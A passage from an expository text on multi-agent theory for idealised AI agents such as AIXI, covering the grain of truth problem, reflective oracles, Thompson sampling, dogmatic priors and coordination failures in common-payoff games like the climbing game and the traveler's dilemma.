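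Wyeth doesn't consider the matter settled. He is still puzzled by the possibility that a trained system might realise that it is part of the world and that its rewards are physical events like any others, and then lose interest in them. The Cartesian boundary prevents AIXI from realising this.

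## Two AIXIs in one world, and the oracle that lets them model each other

Suppose a second robot, also controlled by AIXI, starts picking apples in the same orchard. Each robot has its own Cartesian boundary, but the second takes apples that the first was about to pick, so whatever computes the second robot's actions also helps determine the first robot's percepts. Each AIXI is therefore outside its own world but inside the other's. This creates a difficulty unrelated to reward, because AIXI has no hypothesis for a world that contains another AIXI.

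### One game, and an environment for each agent

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe such situations with a single function σ, the game. At each step, all *n* agents act at once. The game takes their *n* actions and returns *n* percepts, one for each agent, with rewards between 0 and 1. An agent sees only its own actions and percepts, though an observation may show it what the others did. The probability of a joint history *h* of *t* steps is

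$$\sigma^{\pi}(h) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a^i_k \mid h^i_{<k})\Big]\;\sigma(e_k \mid h_{<k}\,a_k)$$

Here π*ᵢ* is the policy of agent *i*, and *h*ⁱ with the subscript <*k* is the history of what that agent did and received before step *k*. Symbols without a superscript cover all the agents. The policies' probabilities are multiplied because the agents choose independently at each step, given their histories.

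This definition covers most of game theory, including competitive, cooperative and mixed games. Every reward comes from σ, which computes it from what all the agents have done. It can send every agent the same number, as when the scale under the basket sends its reading to both robots.

Combining σ with the policies of all the other agents, and averaging over everything one agent doesn't see, gives a rule that takes that agent's actions and returns its percepts. This rule is an ordinary environment, which Leike and colleagues call the agent's subjective environment, σ*ᵢ*. In it, the second robot is only one more cause of percepts, alongside the wind and the scale.

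All the single-agent results therefore carry over if the agent's hypothesis class contains σ*ᵢ* and so gives it positive weight.

AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, but when two AIXIs share a world, the first one's environment includes the second, which no program can compute. In an easy game, the second AIXI might behave like some simple program, for example if one action always gives a reward of 1 and AIXI always takes it. But this isn't guaranteed, and when the second AIXI doesn't match any program, the first gives the true environment a prior weight of exactly zero, which no amount of experience can correct.

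More computing power doesn't help. If both agents have a halting oracle and consider all programs that use one, then weighing all those programs takes a stronger oracle than any of them has. Limits on computing power don't help either, because an agent that considers every program up to some size and running time needs far more time than any one of them. A Bayesian agent is usually more powerful than the environments it considers, and two equal agents can't each be more powerful than the other. As MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015) points out, agents in the real world are never more powerful than the environment they are in. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety.)

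The agents also can't predict each other by running each other's code. If each program runs the other, neither ever finishes.

### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists had met the same difficulty in repeated games. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who know their own payoffs but not each other's strategies. Each player starts with beliefs about what the others will do, updates them by Bayes' rule, and always plays a best response to them. For two players, the working-paper version gives the condition that each assigns positive probability to the strategy the other actually uses, which Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth. If this condition holds, the players eventually predict the play accurately and settle, at least approximately, into a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

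The proof first shows that predictions of actual play become accurate, because the strategy being played, if it starts with positive weight, gains weight relative to the alternatives as evidence comes in, just as the true program does in the universal mixture. It then shows that when every player responds optimally to accurate predictions, nobody can gain much by changing strategy, which is what an approximate equilibrium means. No player needs to know the others' payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

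Beliefs that meet the condition are much harder to find. One example comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in each round by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the possible strategies are "cooperate until step *t*, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever", with one strategy for each *t* and one that never defects first. A player with any beliefs over this class should cooperate until it becomes too likely that the other is about to defect, and then defect forever. That strategy is also in the class, so two such players have a grain of truth. They either cooperate forever or, from some step on, defect forever.

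Suppose the class also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The best response to a tit-for-tat player can be to return to cooperation after both have defected, but no strategy in the enlarged class does that. The best response is then outside the class, and the players again give each other's strategies a probability of zero.

The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class. A class consisting of one Nash equilibrium qualifies, but its players have nothing to learn. The class of all possible strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each strategy a positive probability. Hutter listed the problem among his field's open questions in 2009.

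### Why matching pennies looked fatal

Several theorems suggested that no good solution existed. The standard illustration is matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin. The first player receives 1 if the sides match, and the second receives 1 if they differ. Suppose the first player believes that the second will show heads with probability *q*. Showing heads then has an expected payoff of *q*, and showing tails has 1 − *q*, so one side is better unless *q* = 1/2. If the first player always shows the better side, an opponent who can predict this wins every time. In the only equilibrium of a single round, both players show each side with probability 1/2. But even when *q* = 1/2, Bayesian players have no reason to randomise, since always showing heads is just as good.

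John Nachbar turned this tension into impossibility theorems in 1997 and 2005. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, restate them as four conditions that no class of strategies can meet together in repeated games such as this one:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the class remains closed under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
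- **Purity:** for every randomising strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed probability ε.
- **Consistency:** each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

The problem is roughly that if the class contains a player's deterministic strategy, it also contains an opponent that computes the same strategy and always shows the side that beats it. The player must be able to learn to predict this opponent, but if it did, it would stop losing.

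In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young instead changed the payoffs slightly, adding to each a small number drawn from a continuous distribution. Suppose a match on heads now pays the first player 1.003 instead of 1. The player is then indifferent between heads and tails only if it believes that the opponent shows heads with probability exactly 1/2.003. For almost every such change, the players' beliefs never equal the required value, so players who maximise their expected payoff never randomise. Deterministic players either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they have predicted, and in both cases they don't reach the equilibrium.

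### An oracle that may answer at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) offers a way out with a new kind of oracle. In the paper, probabilistic Turing machines, which can flip coins, can also query an oracle *O*. Each query specifies a machine *T*, an input *x* and a rational number *p* between 0 and 1, and asks whether *T* outputs 1 on input *x* with probability greater than *p*. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. *T* may query the same oracle while it runs, and the oracle's answers may be random, drawn independently each time.

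The oracle is reflective if, for every question,

$$P\big(T^O(x)=1\big) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1$$

$$P\big(T^O(x)=0\big) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0$$

where *T*ᴼ(*x*) is the output of *T* when it runs with access to *O*. If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, the oracle has to answer 1 for every *p* below 0.7 and 0 for every *p* above it. At exactly 0.7 neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer either way or flip a coin with any bias.

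The conditions constrain the oracle less when a machine sometimes runs forever. If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts, the conditions fix the oracle's answers for *p* below 0.3 and above 0.5, but not in between. In the stricter version of the definition that Wyeth and colleagues use, the oracle has a single crossover point in this gap, perhaps 0.4, and answers 1 below it and 0 above it. In effect, it assigns the missing probability of 0.2 to the two outputs, and every machine that queries it gets answers consistent with the same assignment.

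An agent with access to the oracle can find the crossover point by repeated halving. It asks about *p* = 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and after ten questions it knows the point to within about a thousandth. It never runs the machine it is asking about, so two agents can each find out what the other will probably do without falling into an endless loop.

One objection is that a program could ask the oracle about itself and do the opposite of what it predicts. Let *M* be a program that asks the oracle whether *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. *M* can ask this because a standard construction lets a program obtain its own source code. If the oracle answers 1 with probability *x*, then *M* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*.

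If 1 − *x* were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 for certain, so *x* would be 1 and 1 − *x* would be 0, a contradiction. If 1 − *x* were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 for certain, so *x* would be 0 and 1 − *x* would be 1, again a contradiction. So 1 − *x* must be 1/2. The oracle then answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, *M* outputs each bit half the time, and both conditions hold. Every reflective oracle must treat this program the same way.

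The same argument works for thresholds other than one half. If *M* asked about 0.7 instead, we would get 1 − *x* = 0.7, so the oracle would answer 1 with probability 0.3. Randomizing keeps the oracle consistent where a definite answer would contradict itself.

An oracle can have too much freedom in how it answers. Suppose a program *N* queries the oracle with the same question about itself and outputs the answer. If the oracle always answers 1, *N* always outputs 1, so the answer is correct. Always answering 0 is also consistent, and so is answering with a fair coin flip. Different reflective oracles will therefore answer differently, which matters when two agents use different oracles.

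Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that all programs can be treated consistently at the same time, which doesn't follow from the fact that one program can be. Their procedure takes any assignment of answers to all possible questions, works out how each machine would behave given those answers, and revises the answers to fit the behaviour. A reflective oracle is an assignment that this procedure can leave unchanged, and an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that one exists.

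### How agents choose with the oracle

In the same paper, an agent makes its whole decision with a single question. Suppose it can take action 0 or action 1, with expected utilities *u*₀ and *u*₁ between 0 and 1. Let *E* be a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1 - u_0 + 1}{2}$$

This is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether *E* outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, and takes the action whose number the oracle returns. If action 0 has utility 1 and action 1 has utility 0.75, *E* outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes the better action. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may randomise, which doesn't change the agent's expected utility.

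The machine *E* simulates the agent's world, which may contain other agents of the same kind. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities with which two such agents show heads in matching pennies, and let action 1 be heads. For the first agent, heads is worth *q* and tails 1 − *q*, so its machine outputs 1 with probability (*q* − (1 − *q*) + 1)/2, which is *q*. The second agent's machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − *p*. The first agent therefore always shows heads if *q* is above one half, and always shows tails if it is below. The second does the reverse with *p*. If *q* were above one half, *p* would be 1, and then *q* would have to be 0. If *q* were below one half, *p* would be 0, and then *q* would have to be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so *q* is one half, and similar reasoning gives *p* = 1/2. The agents play the equilibrium although neither contains a rule for randomising, because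 the oracle supplies the randomness.

In every one-shot game with finitely many players and two actions each, the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their questions reflectively. For any equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle produces it. The result extends to more actions by comparing them in turn. Fallenstein and colleagues see this as a new foundation for game theory. The classical theory needs a list of the players, though players are "no more fundamentally special than rocks or clouds". Here each agent finds the other players by the same reasoning it uses to find everything else in its world.

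### Reflective AIXI

The agents above know their world and choose once. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) extends the idea to agents that learn. It replaces the programs in Solomonoff's hypothesis class with probabilistic machines that can consult a reflective oracle. The resulting predictor is itself such a machine, so its hypothesis class includes worlds that contain copies of the predictor.

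The predictor draws a machine at random according to the prior weights and uses the oracle to find the probability that this machine would have produced the data so far. With that probability, it keeps the machine and outputs the machine's next bit. Otherwise it draws again. Machines that might run forever would block this process, so the predictor first uses the halving procedure to replace each one with a version that always halts.

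The oracle lets a predictor model a sequence built to defeat it, in which each new bit is the one the predictor gave the lower probability. An ordinary Solomonoff predictor never gives the true next bit of such a sequence more than an even chance, and no hypothesis in its class matches the source, because the source has to compute the predictor. The reflective predictor does have a matching hypothesis, and its predictions converge to the true probabilities. These are one half at every step because the oracle randomises whenever the two bits are equally likely.

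Reflective AIXI plans with this kind of mixture instead of the universal mixture. Its hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs, and if it learns that it is in one of them, it roughly plays a Nash equilibrium. Leike and colleagues note that the 2015 work stated without proof that the oracle suffices to compute an optimal policy. The sampling method also requires prior weights that a program can calculate to any chosen precision, as a comment under the forum post *Single bit reflective oracles are enough* points out. The usual weights in Solomonoff's theory can only be approximated from below.

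### The class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues filled these gaps in 2016. Their hypothesis class consists of every environment that a probabilistic machine with a given reflective oracle can compute. The oracle assigns the probability that is missing when a machine fails to halt. They show that a Bayesian mixture of the whole class also belongs to the class, and that a machine with the oracle can compute an optimal policy for every environment in it. To choose between two actions, the machine approximates their values as closely as needed, builds the machine *E* from them, and queries the oracle once about *E*.

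Together, these results solve the problem that ordinary AIXI cannot. The agent that is optimal for the mixture is a machine with the oracle. To each such agent, a computable game that contains several of them is also a machine with the oracle, so the agent's prior gives that game positive weight and therefore has a grain of truth, even though the other agents are as powerful as it is.

The optimal policies in this construction may randomise when two actions are equally good. Deterministic optimal policies always exist, but usually no machine with the oracle can compute them. This is why Nachbar's theorem does not rule out the construction. Wyeth and colleagues show that the construction violates the purity condition, using a policy that goes through a list of all the machines and, at step *t*, does the opposite of what the oracle reports for the *t*-th machine. Any deterministic policy in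 the class is somewhere on the list, and at the corresponding step the contrary policy gives zero probability to the deterministic policy's action.

Foster and Young's result doesn't apply to the class because the class has only countably many members. A real number drawn from a continuous distribution is almost never one that a machine with the oracle can compute, so a game with their altered payoffs almost never belongs to the class. For payoffs that can be computed this way, the oracle can make the values of two actions exactly equal, because its answers about machines that don't halt are not fully determined. Foster and Young's theorem still holds for payoffs that vary continuously, so the solution depends on assuming that payoffs are computable.

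### Why limit computability matters

The fixed-point proof gives no method for finding a reflective oracle, and it leaves open whether the oracle is far less computable than AIXI. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Their program lists all possible questions and searches a tree of provisional oracles. At level *k*, a provisional oracle answers the first *k* questions with probabilities that are multiples of 1/2^*k*. The program runs the machines in those questions for *k* steps and checks whether any answer already violates the conditions. If none does, it moves on to level *k* + 1, where it refines the answers and adds a question. If every refinement fails, it goes back and tries another candidate. Each level has only finitely many candidates, so the program returns to any level only finitely often, and its answers converge to those of a true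 reflective oracle.

With this oracle, the agents' optimal policies are limit computable too, whereas Leike and Hutter found only a nearly optimal version of AIXI to be limit computable. The oracle removes both obstacles that AIXI faces. It completes every hypothesis, so the agent need not determine whether the percepts will ever stop. It also returns an acceptable answer in a tie, so the agent need not detect ties.

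For the grain of truth problem, this means that a program can approximate what these agents would do. The result also shows that a reflective oracle can't serve in general as a halting oracle, even though it answers questions about the outputs of machines. If it could, a machine with access to the limit-computable oracle could calculate the oracle's answer about that machine, without any randomness, and do the opposite. The program *M* avoided contradiction only because the oracle's answer about it was random.

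### Convergence when the agents know the game

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes that agents have a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues inferred that Bayesian agents in a repeated game would converge to equilibrium, but they didn't construct the required class of strategies or prove that it met the theorem's conditions. They also wrote that each agent must know that the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, correct both points.

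The main step is to construct a strategy ζ (zeta) that represents an agent's ignorance about another agent. ζ must belong to the class, and for every strategy π in the class there must be a constant *c* > 0 such that ζ gives every sequence of actions at least *c* times the probability that π gives it. A plain weighted average would do if the weights added up to 1, but simplicity weights in Solomonoff's style add up to less. Correcting for this in the obvious way requires dividing by a quantity that can only be approximated from below. Instead, a machine queries the oracle about its own completed probabilities and divides by those. This is another use of self-reference that would lead to a paradox without an oracle that can randomise.

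Each agent now treats every other agent as if it followed ζ, and plays a best response. Wyeth and colleagues prove that this satisfies Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in any computable repeated game where each agent knows the payoffs and sees the others' actions. For every ε > 0, with probability 1, the agents from some time on play almost as they would in some ε-Nash equilibrium, where no agent could gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. In repeated matching pennies, agents that care little about the future eventually show heads about half the time.

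The theorem puts no bound on how long this takes. Until then, the agents may play quite differently. Wyeth and colleagues give the example of an agent that has seen its opponent choose mostly rock in rock, paper, scissors. It should choose paper rather than randomise evenly, which is the game's equilibrium strategy.

### Unknown games and Thompson sampling

Bayesian agents that don't know the game can fail to converge even if each has a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues construct an example from matching pennies and the dogmatic prior, which keeps an agent from ever departing from a particular policy. The first agent's prior favours repeating heads, heads, tails, and the second's favours always playing heads. The first agent wins when the coins match, so it wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins the rest. Either could win every round by changing its policy while the other's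 stayed the same, but their priors keep both from trying, so they never reach equilibrium.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, supplies the exploration that the agents lack. An agent that uses it draws one environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts as though that environment were the true one, rather than planning against the whole mixture. After a while it updates its beliefs on what has happened and draws again.

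The agent follows each draw for one effective horizon, which is the number of steps that contain all but a small fraction ε of the remaining weight on future rewards. The horizon is longer for an agent that gives more weight to distant rewards. If each step counts for 0.9 times the one before, half of the weight lies within the next 7 steps, and 99% within the next 44. The agent reduces ε towards zero over time so that its experiments get longer.

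Suppose an agent gives 99% probability to the hypothesis that any departure from its habit leads to zero reward forever, and 1% to the hypothesis that a departure would double its reward. A Bayes-optimal agent would keep to its habit. Habitual behaviour produces the same percepts under both hypotheses, so the probability it gives the optimistic one would stay at 1%. A Thompson sampler draws the optimistic hypothesis about once in a hundred draws, and then tries the departure. If the pessimistic hypothesis is false, one departure is enough to show that.

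If the fear was justified, the attempt is a disaster. Thompson sampling is still asymptotically optimal, meaning that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero. The definition measures both values from the agent's present situation. Once an agent is in a trap that no agent could escape, its value equals the best achievable value, so it can fall into the trap and still meet the definition.

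Leike and colleagues state a convergence theorem for agents like this that doesn't require them to know the game, and Wyeth and colleagues treat it more fully, allowing any finite number of actions. If all the agents use Thompson sampling over the class of environments that machines with the oracle can compute, then in every computable game and for every ε > 0, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of a best response converges to 1. The game need not repeat or have any other special structure. The agents need not know how many others there are, or even that there are any, because other agents are part of the environments they consider. With the limit-computable oracle, their policies are also limit computable.

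The equilibrium in this theorem is weaker than the one fully informed agents can play. Agents that know each other's policies can plan optimal responses even to events that never occur, which game theorists call subgame perfection. Agents that learn the game from experience cannot find out what would follow such events, so they may hold false beliefs about them. For example, an agent may avoid an action because it expects a punishment that nobody would carry out.

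The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. If two agents each receive a reward of 1 for driving on the same side of the road and 0 otherwise, then driving on the left, driving on the right, and choosing at random are all equilibria. Choosing at random gives each agent an average reward of only one half, so agents may converge to an equilibrium and still do poorly, even when they all receive equal rewards.

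### One oracle for everyone

Even with limit computability, these results require unlimited computing power. When Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor presented reflective AIXI, they acknowledged that "the real world doesn't contain reflective oracles!" They expect real systems to need a way of being uncertain about mathematical facts instead, because an agent with limited time can't work out exactly what another agent's program will do.

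The agents must also all use the same oracle, an assumption that is harder to defend. Each agent's hypothesis class contains only what machines with its own oracle can compute. For any probability distribution over sequences, some reflective oracle lets a machine compute it, but machines with any one oracle can compute only countably many distributions. No reflective oracle therefore covers everything that the others do. If two agents used different oracles, one might again assign zero probability to the other's policy.

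In the road example, each of the three equilibria corresponds to a consistent way of answering the two drivers' questions, just as the program *N* allowed three consistent answers. When both drivers know the game and use the same oracle, its answers already determine which equilibrium they reach, so they never have to negotiate. With two oracles, one might select the left and the other the right, even though each was consistent by itself. Critics have objected that reflective oracles therefore solve the difficult problem of choosing among equilibria in advance, for all possible games at once.

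Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify for agents in general. They suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. The assumption is also less demanding for an agent that uses its oracle only to model itself and its world, because every reflective oracle covers all ordinary computable environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a variant called reflective universal inductors, which also provides a grain of truth for agents that predict their own actions.

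A rival approach avoids the common oracle by not requiring a hypothesis to predict everything. It uses incomplete models, which only restrict what may happen. For example, a model might specify that the second of two bits will be the opposite of the first, without assigning probabilities to the first bit's value. An agent that can't simulate an equally powerful opponent might still notice such regularities in the opponent's behaviour.

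Since such a model doesn't give probabilities for everything, the agent can't maximise expected reward. Under the proposal, it instead minimises its greatest possible regret, the difference between what it gets and what the best choice would have got it. In matching pennies, suppose the first player has no idea what the second will do, and shows heads with probability *s*. Its expected regret is 1 − *s* if the opponent shows heads, and *s* if the opponent shows tails. The larger of the two is smallest at *s* = 1/2, so the player's own decision rule makes it randomise evenly, without needing an oracle to supply the randomness. But theorems about how such agents behave towards each other over time were only a hope in the original proposal, whereas agents with a common oracle provably converge.

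## A team of agents paid the same reward

The two drivers who must keep to the same side of the road always receive equal rewards, and they may still end up choosing sides at random. Theirs is a common-payoff game, in which the game sends every agent the same number. In the notation for σ, where agent *i* receives the reward *r*ⁱₜ at step *t*, this means

$$r^1_t = r^2_t = \cdots = r^n_t \quad\text{at every step of every history}$$

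A theorist can stipulate that all the agents receive the same reward, as with the scale under the robots' basket. This removes every conflict of interest, provided that the agents also give future rewards the same weight. A robot that counts only today's apples and one that counts a year's would disagree about whether to spend the day mending the ladder. If one agent in a team following the best available joint policy could gain by changing its policy alone, everyone's reward would rise, so the joint policy wouldn't have been the best. The best joint policy is therefore always a Nash equilibrium. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, trace this observation to work on the economics of teams in 1972. The prisoner's dilemma can't occur in such a team, because it requires a player who gains from the other's loss.

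The converse is false. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) proves that a common-payoff game can have equilibria that are worse than the best outcome by an arbitrarily large margin.

### One crate and two markets

Suppose two robots have to carry a crate of apples together, and each chooses market A or market B without consulting the other. If both choose A, they each receive a reward of 1. If both choose B, they each receive 0.6. If they choose different markets, the crate stays where it is and both receive 0.

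Both choosing A is an equilibrium, since a robot that switched to B alone would get 0 instead of 1. But both choosing B is an equilibrium too, since a robot that switched to A alone would get 0 instead of 0.6. Let *p* be the probability that one robot gives to the other's choosing A. Then A is worth *p* and B is worth 0.6(1 − *p*), so A is better only if

$$p > 0.6(1-p), \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > 0.375$$

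There is also a third equilibrium, in which each robot chooses A with probability *p* = 0.375. Each robot's average reward is then 0.375, less than if both chose A or both chose B. The machine *E* that compares the two markets outputs 1, for A, with probability 0.8*p* + 0.2, which equals one half exactly when *p* is 0.375. A reflective oracle can therefore send both robots to A, send both to B, or randomise. The convergence theorems for agents with a common oracle guarantee an approximate equilibrium, but it need not be the one at A.

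A robot with no idea what the other will do would set *p* to one half and choose A. Both robots choose B only if they have some reason to expect B, such as a habit, a biased prior or an unlucky start. If the reward for both choosing B were only 0.001, that choice would still be an equilibrium, but a robot would prefer B only if it were at least about 99.9% sure that the other would choose B.

Giving both robots the same policy doesn't solve the problem. Developers often do this by training a whole team with one set of parameters. If each robot chooses A with probability *p*, the average reward is *p*² + 0.6(1 − *p*)². This is lowest at *p* = 0.375 and rises towards both ends, so training that improves the policy in small steps ends with both robots always choosing A if *p* starts above 0.375, and always choosing B if it starts below.

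Emmons and colleagues prove that when the members of a team are interchangeable and share a policy, any policy that no small shared change can improve is a Nash equilibrium. If it weren't, one member could gain by switching to some action. Suppose every member instead shifted a tiny probability δ to that action. The chance that exactly one of them changes its behaviour is proportional to δ, while the chance that two or more do is proportional to δ², which is far smaller. The small shared change would therefore help, which contradicts the assumption. This means developers have to change at least two members to improve a team that has stopped at B.

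Sharing a policy can also rule out the best outcome altogether. In another of their examples, two taxis can each drive a group of passengers home or another group to work. The team receives 2 if the taxis go different ways and 1 if they go the same way. The best shared policy is for each to toss a coin, which yields 1.5 on average. Tossing coins is an equilibrium, but an unstable one, because once one taxi leans towards home the other strictly prefers work. When Emmons and colleagues searched for the best shared policy in games with random payoffs, between 36% and 60% of the games, depending on their size, had solutions that were unstable in this way. (Whether a robot should take its own choice as evidence about an identical robot's choice is a separate matter, which the case of identical twins raises.)

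### Learners that settle for less

The robots in the crate example know the payoffs. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studies agents that learn them by playing the same game many times. The agents use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings and picks the action with the highest estimate more and more often. One kind of agent ignores the others and estimates only the value of its own actions. The other kind observes what everyone does, learns the value of every combination of actions, and counts how often its partners have chosen each of their actions.

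Claus and Boutilier argue that both kinds converge to an equilibrium if they explore less and less over time. Which equilibrium they reach depends on the payoffs. The standard hard case is their climbing game, in which two agents each have three actions and both receive the number in the table. (Rescaling would bring the rewards between 0 and 1 without changing anything.)

| First agent's action | Second agent: x | Second agent: y | Second agent: z |
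|---|---|---|---|
| x | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| y | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| z | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, when both agents choose x. But they begin by exploring at random, and against a random partner the first agent's x earns an average of (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates these averages for all the actions: −7.7 for the first agent's y and 3.7 for its z, and −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7 for the second agent's x, y and z. Only z has a positive average for either agent, so both turn to z and receive 5. The second agent then finds that y brings 6 against z, and once it has settled on y, the first finds that y brings 7. They stay there because moving to x alone would bring −30.

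The safe third action, z, makes the first agent much less willing to choose x. If the first agent is sure that the second will choose x or y, it needs to give x a probability of only 47% to prefer x to y. But z brings 6 against y and never brings a negative reward, so the first agent prefers x to z only if it gives x a probability above 77%.

The agents of the second kind have learned the whole table and can tell that 7 is less than 11, but they continue with y because each correctly expects the other to do so.

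Claus and Boutilier tried to get such agents to explore more optimistically. In one version, an agent values each action by the best reward it could bring if the partner chose the matching action. This did badly in a game with two equally good equilibria, because the two agents can each aim for a different one. Weighting the best reward by the probability that the partner would choose the matching action worked much better, and reached a best equilibrium every time in experiments they call preliminary. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the climbing game as a test, and reports that many newer algorithms still stop at a safe, inferior outcome.

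AIXI has an advantage over these learners because it plans ahead, and so can accept a loss now in order to lead its partner somewhere better. Suppose the two robots have been taking the crate to B, with *n* trips to go. One of them considers choosing A for two trips. If the other follows from the second trip on, the total is *n* − 1. If it doesn't, the first robot goes back to B, and the total is 0.6(*n* − 2). Staying at B throughout brings 0.6*n*. The attempt is worth making if the probability that the other robot follows is greater than

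$$\frac{6}{2n+1}$$

That is 29% with ten trips left and 3% with a hundred. A patient Bayesian robot would therefore leave B for a fairly small chance of doing better, but only if its prior allows for that chance.

### A prior that forbids the attempt

The dogmatic prior, which kept the players of matching pennies from equilibrium, can rule that hope out. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct it from any universal mixture ξ and any computable policy π, such as "always choose B". They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure, ν pays a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. The new prior combines the two:

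$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The new prior is still universal, because it gives some weight to every program that ξ does. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so no percept can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.1, the agent gives hell a probability of about 91%, both at the start and after a million steps. If it leaves π, it can then expect a reward of at most 0.09 per step, even if leaving brings the highest possible reward whenever ν is false. So the agent follows π for as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so.

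In the crate example, a much less dogmatic prior is enough to keep a robot at B. Staying at B is worth 0.6 per trip, and leaving is worth at most 1 if it doesn't lead to hell, so a robot that gives hell a probability above 40% never tries A. If both robots have such a prior, each correctly predicts that the other will choose B and that the reward will be 0.6. Giving both robots the same reward doesn't help, because each fears what would happen if it left B, and both would share the consequences.

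One dogmatic robot is enough to hold back a team. If its partner doesn't share its fear but expects it to stay at B, the partner's best choice is also B. But Leike and Hutter's agent abandons its policy once the policy looks nearly worthless, so the partner could get it to leave B by choosing A until B looks that bad. Neither robot would receive any reward in the meantime.

Stronger dogma can also keep a team in habits that are not an equilibrium. Suppose one robot alternates between A and B while the other always chooses B. Their reward averages 0.3, and either could raise it by changing alone. But neither will change if each believes there is a more than 70% chance that doing so leads to hell.

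Leike and Hutter construct a second bad prior for an agent that lives for a fixed number of steps *m*. Their universal machine uses the first *m* bits of each program to scramble the agent's actions before the rest of the program reads them. Every scrambling is equally likely, so all policies have the same expected reward and the agent is indifferent among them. Whether two such robots ever moved a crate would depend on how they broke ties.

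Nobody would choose these universal machines on purpose, and Leike and Hutter call the second one unnatural, since its shortest program has more than *m* bits. They show that being universal doesn't exclude such priors, and they report no accepted way of identifying a natural machine that would exclude them. The remedies they mention change how the agent acts. One adds exploration that the agent's own beliefs don't justify, and another makes the agent optimistic about what it hasn't tried. Thompson sampling also adds exploration. For a team, though, it matters who explores and when, because a robot that tries A alone for one trip loses 0.6 and learns nothing about whether the other would have followed.

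### Almost the same reward

So far all the rewards have been exactly equal. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give an example in which the team does far worse when the rewards are only nearly equal.

Two AI agents each provide one part of a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so its quality *q* is the lower of the two numbers. The people who use the service care only about *q*. Each agent's payoff is *q* plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality, 2 if both chose the same, or 0 if it chose the higher.

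If both choose 7, each receives 7 + 2 = 9. But if one agent lowers its quality to 6, it receives 6 + 4 = 10 and the other receives 6.

| Both choose | Each receives | An agent that goes one lower receives |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | (not possible) |

When both agents choose the same level above 0, either can gain a point by going one lower, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and receive 2. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning algorithms to end up there. This game is called the traveler's dilemma. They point out that adding more quality levels, which makes the bonus of up to 4 small by comparison, brings the agents' interests as close together as one likes. With levels from 0 to 7,000 and the same bonus, both agents would receive 7,002 at the top, but the only equilibrium would still pay 2.

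Without the bonus, this is a common-payoff game, and choosing 7 is never worse than choosing a lower number, whatever the other agent does. Exactly equal payoffs therefore make a large difference here, but a designer who builds two agents separately and gets each one's goal almost right doesn't achieve exact equality.

The result also depends on what counts as an equilibrium. When both agents choose 7, neither can gain more than 1 by changing alone, so this is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium with an epsilon of 1. Emmons and colleagues prove that good solutions of a common-payoff game remain epsilon-Nash equilibria when the agents' payoffs differ slightly. But an agent that maximises expected reward will leave such an equilibrium to gain even one more point.

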